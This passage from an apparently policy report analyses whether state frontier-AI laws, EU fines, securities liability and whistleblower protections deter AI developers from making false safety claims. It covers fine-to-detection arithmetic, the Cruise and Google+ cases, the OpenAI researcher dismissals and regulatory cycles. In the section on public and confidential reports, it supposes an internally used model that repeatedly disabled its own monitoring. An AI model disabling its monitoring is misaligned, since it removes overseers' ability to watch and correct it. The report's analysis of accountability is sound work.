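All three states also require a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years and, where possible, explain the redaction. This could help future investigators, because information redacted in 2027 should still exist if a safety claim comes under suspicion in 2029. The rule does not cover test results that the developer never put in the document.

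The European Commission has stronger powers on paper. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. Its main constraint is likely to be a lack of staff and expertise.

### Whether the fines would deter anyone

For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or less than 18 hours of sales. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had more than $400 billion of revenue in 2025, or about $1 million every 80 seconds.

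A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected fine is larger than the gain from misreporting. The detection likelihood therefore has to exceed:

gain from misreporting / fine

Suppose a misleading system card lets a developer avoid a short delay that would have cost it $50 million in profit. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for the fine alone to deter the developer.

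| Penalty | Largest fine | Detection likelihood needed |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in California | $1 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| One repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| The same in New York before its law was amended | $30 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| Ten violations in each of the three states | $66 million | 76% |
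| EU, for a developer with $6 billion of revenue | $180 million | 28% |
| EU, for a developer with $400 billion of revenue | $12 billion | 0.4% |

The fourth row assumes that courts would count each false statement as a separate violation, which the state laws don't specify. If a court counted a whole system card as one violation, the three states together could fine a first offender at most $3 million.

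Dyck and colleagues estimate that about a third of corporate frauds come to light. At that rate, the EU's maximum fine would be just enough to deter the smaller developer, but no combination of state fines in the table would be enough. The chance of detecting a false safety claim is unknown and could be much lower, since a false claim about a safeguard does not drain a company's cash. The Commission may also impose a fine far below the EU maximum.

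The calculation leaves out other consequences of being caught. A developer might lose customers or have to add the safeguards it had avoided, and a public case by an attorney general could prompt investors to sue. The state fines may therefore matter mostly because they come with an official finding that a company misled people, and less because they reduce its profits.

### When public and confidential reports disagree

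The confidential filings create a second record of the same risks. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that regulators and investors may compare this record with what the companies say publicly. A mismatch could violate the AI laws and also expose the company to claims under securities or consumer law.

Their main example is Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it also had to describe the accident to regulators. The full account became public only after California suspended Cruise's permit. In March 2025, a federal court compared the company's public statements with the regulatory record and let important parts of an investors' lawsuit proceed. It found that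 the differences were enough to support the investors' allegations that the statements were false and that Cruise knew it, though the investors still had to prove them.

An AI developer could face the same problem if its system card described the risk of losing control of a model as negligible while its quarterly filing described a version used internally that had repeatedly disabled its monitoring. An official who read both documents would have a reason to investigate. Connecticut has added another possible record by requiring large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' internal reports about catastrophic risk. Officers and directors who receive these summaries can't easily claim later that they didn't know about the reports.

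This check is promising because it does not require anyone to repeat a test, but few people can make the comparison. The three states exempt these filings from public-records laws, so journalists, short sellers and rival researchers cannot read them. Investors who sue usually cannot demand internal documents until a judge finds their claims plausible. In the Cruise case, an accident and a suspended permit made the second record public.

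Sharing the filings with more officials would help because someone would be more likely to notice a contradiction, though it would also raise the risk of a leak. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York could send confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

Comparing records also catches contradictions much better than it catches vagueness. For instance, Anthropic's vague public statement about how much AI had sped up its research did not contradict its more precise private estimate. Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public because a court is less likely to measure it against a precise definition. This is sensible legal advice, but a system card written that way would tell readers less. The threat of liability may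 therefore reduce false statements partly by leading companies to replace them with statements too vague to test.

### Securities law and exaggerated AI claims

Securities law already punishes some exaggeration about AI. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with promoting AI abilities they could not substantiate. One had called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor" (Weiner, 2026, *Inflated AI claims are under fire*). The firms settled for a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

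Courts treat claims that someone could check differently from puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes a case against the lender Upstart, whose executives had called the company's AI model a "fairly magical thing". The court considered this puffery, but it let investors sue over claims that the model had a significant advantage over traditional credit scores and responded quickly to changes in the economy.

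The Cruise court made a similar distinction. It dismissed complaints about the phrase "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. It allowed complaints about "Level 4" autonomy, a term with a technical definition. A developer that reports a score on a named benchmark, or declares a model below a defined danger threshold, is probably making a checkable claim too.

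Lawsuits over AI claims are still uncommon. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, which implies about 15 in 2024 and 7 in 2023. Weiner cites another count, of 51 cases over five years, most of which alleged exaggerated AI abilities. The rise since 2023 might reflect more exaggeration, more scrutiny, or more companies talking about AI.

Investors also sue companies for understating the risks of AI, but the examples Bloomberg Government describes concern risks to the companies' own revenue. For example, the software company Sprinklr allegedly failed to warn that its AI products would divert staff from its main business. A hidden danger to the public can also matter to investors. In the Cruise case, the accident threatened the company's permission to operate.

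The rules against fraud also apply when a private company sells shares. In April 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the founder of Nate, a private company whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases. It alleged that contract workers had completed the purchases by hand while the founder raised more than $42 million. But these rules are harder for investors in private companies to enforce, because they cannot rely on a fall in a public share price to prove their losses.

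### What changes when a developer sells shares to the public

A company faces much greater liability for a false safety statement when it lists its shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, it is liable for material misstatements and misleading omissions in its offering document even if nobody intended to deceive. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason to check the company's claims before the sale.

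Suppose the document for Anthropic's $107.3 billion offering had concealed a serious fault in a safeguard, and the shares fell to 5% below the offer price when investors found out. Investors would lose about $5.4 billion, over a thousand times the largest state fine. Even a much smaller settlement would outweigh the state penalties.

Safety warnings like the ones Anthropic gave before it went public make it harder to accuse a company of hiding a risk, but a warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as hypothetical. In 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network Google+ that had exposed users' private data, and did not disclose it. Its parent company, Alphabet, continued to refer investors to general warnings about such problems. A federal appeals court let an investor lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it.

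This liability has limits. The strict rule covers the offering document but not every later system card. For a statement outside the rule, investors must show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Compensation goes to shareholders, not to members of the public harmed by an unsafe model. Damages depend on a fall in the share price, so investors may have no loss to claim while a boom keeps prices rising.

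### Legal protection for insiders

Employees often expose corporate fraud, but the legal protection for AI developers' staff varies by state.

California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or any violation of SB 53's rules for developers, including a false statement. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates on each investigation, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report about it.

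The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Illinois copied much of this, but it does not include retaliation in its list of violations that carry a fine, and it bars private lawsuits under the act. A worker there would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's final act has no whistleblower provision of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, although the state's general labour law protects some disclosures.

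All of these protections depend on whom the employee tells. California's AI law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not mention journalists or outside assessors. Someone who tells an assessor that a developer left out a bad result may therefore have less protection than someone who tells the attorney general, even if the assessor understands the evidence better.

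None of the three AI laws offers a reward either. A reward of 30% of a $1 million fine would be $300,000, while an employee with $2 million of company shares would lose $400,000 if the disclosure cut the share price by 20%. Federal securities law pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in successful cases with penalties above $1 million, but the employee has to show that the company misled investors.

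A boom raises the value of the shares that insiders risk losing by speaking up, but it also makes it easier for a dismissed researcher to find another job. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger among AI researchers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

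The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A developer has legitimate reasons to control who shares confidential information, even with an assessor it trusts, and a researcher who ignored clear rules could be dismissed fairly. But a company could also use those rules as a pretext to stop an embarrassing disclosure. To tell the two cases apart, an independent person would need to see what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches before.

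The dismissals could reduce detection whichever account is true, because other employees cannot see the evidence and some may decide that any conversation with an assessor is too risky. Clear written permission to answer an assessor's questions would reduce this problem. Under California's law, a judge deciding whether to block retaliation temporarily must consider a similar danger, the chilling effect of retaliation on other employees. But the law may not apply if the dispute concerns only conversations with METR, because METR is not one of the recipients it lists.

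### Whether regulation slackens in a boom

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that financial regulation follows a "regulatory sine curve". Oversight tightens after a crash, when voters are angry, then relaxes as markets recover, because ordinary investors lose interest while the regulated companies keep lobbying. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the dot-com crash, fits the first half of the pattern.

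AI law does not fit a simple version of this theory, because three states passed their first frontier AI laws during an investment boom, and the latest, in Illinois, is in some ways the strictest. The Illinois House approved the bill unanimously (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Where the California and New York laws differed, Illinois generally chose the stronger version, according to DLA Piper (2026).

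Lawmakers weakened the first two laws before they took effect, which gives the theory more support. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. Earlier California proposals had included outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

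An amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final act also lacks the outside audits of earlier drafts. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original obligations were too broad and not specific enough. She may be right, and these changes don't prove that the boom weakened the laws, since bills often lose provisions when there is no boom.

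President Trump has also ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and has called on Congress to pre-empt them. xAI went to court to block a separate California law on disclosing training data. A federal judge refused to block it in March 2026, and the company appealed.

Congress is also considering stricter rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

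| Proposal | Main difference | Possible effect on misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Official evaluations could contradict a developer's claims |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | A developer would have to convince an official, not just publish a report |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for unintended actions of models | Evaluators might see omitted results, and a hidden fault would cost more |

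The last column is inferred from the proposals' main provisions. The SAFE AI Act would probably deter misreporting most, because its liability would grow with the harm to others instead of stopping at a fixed fine. But it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

So far, AI may be a poor test of Coffee's theory. The theory mainly explains how rules weaken after a crisis fades, and almost no rules were specific to frontier AI. Lawmakers may also be responding to the growing abilities of AI models, which can alarm voters while share prices are still rising, so public pressure on AI companies may not follow the market as closely as pressure on banks does.

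Enforcement will be a better test. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers must pay the operating costs of New York's office, and Illinois has a similar rule. This should protect both regulators from budget cuts when legislators lose interest, but it cannot make them open an investigation.
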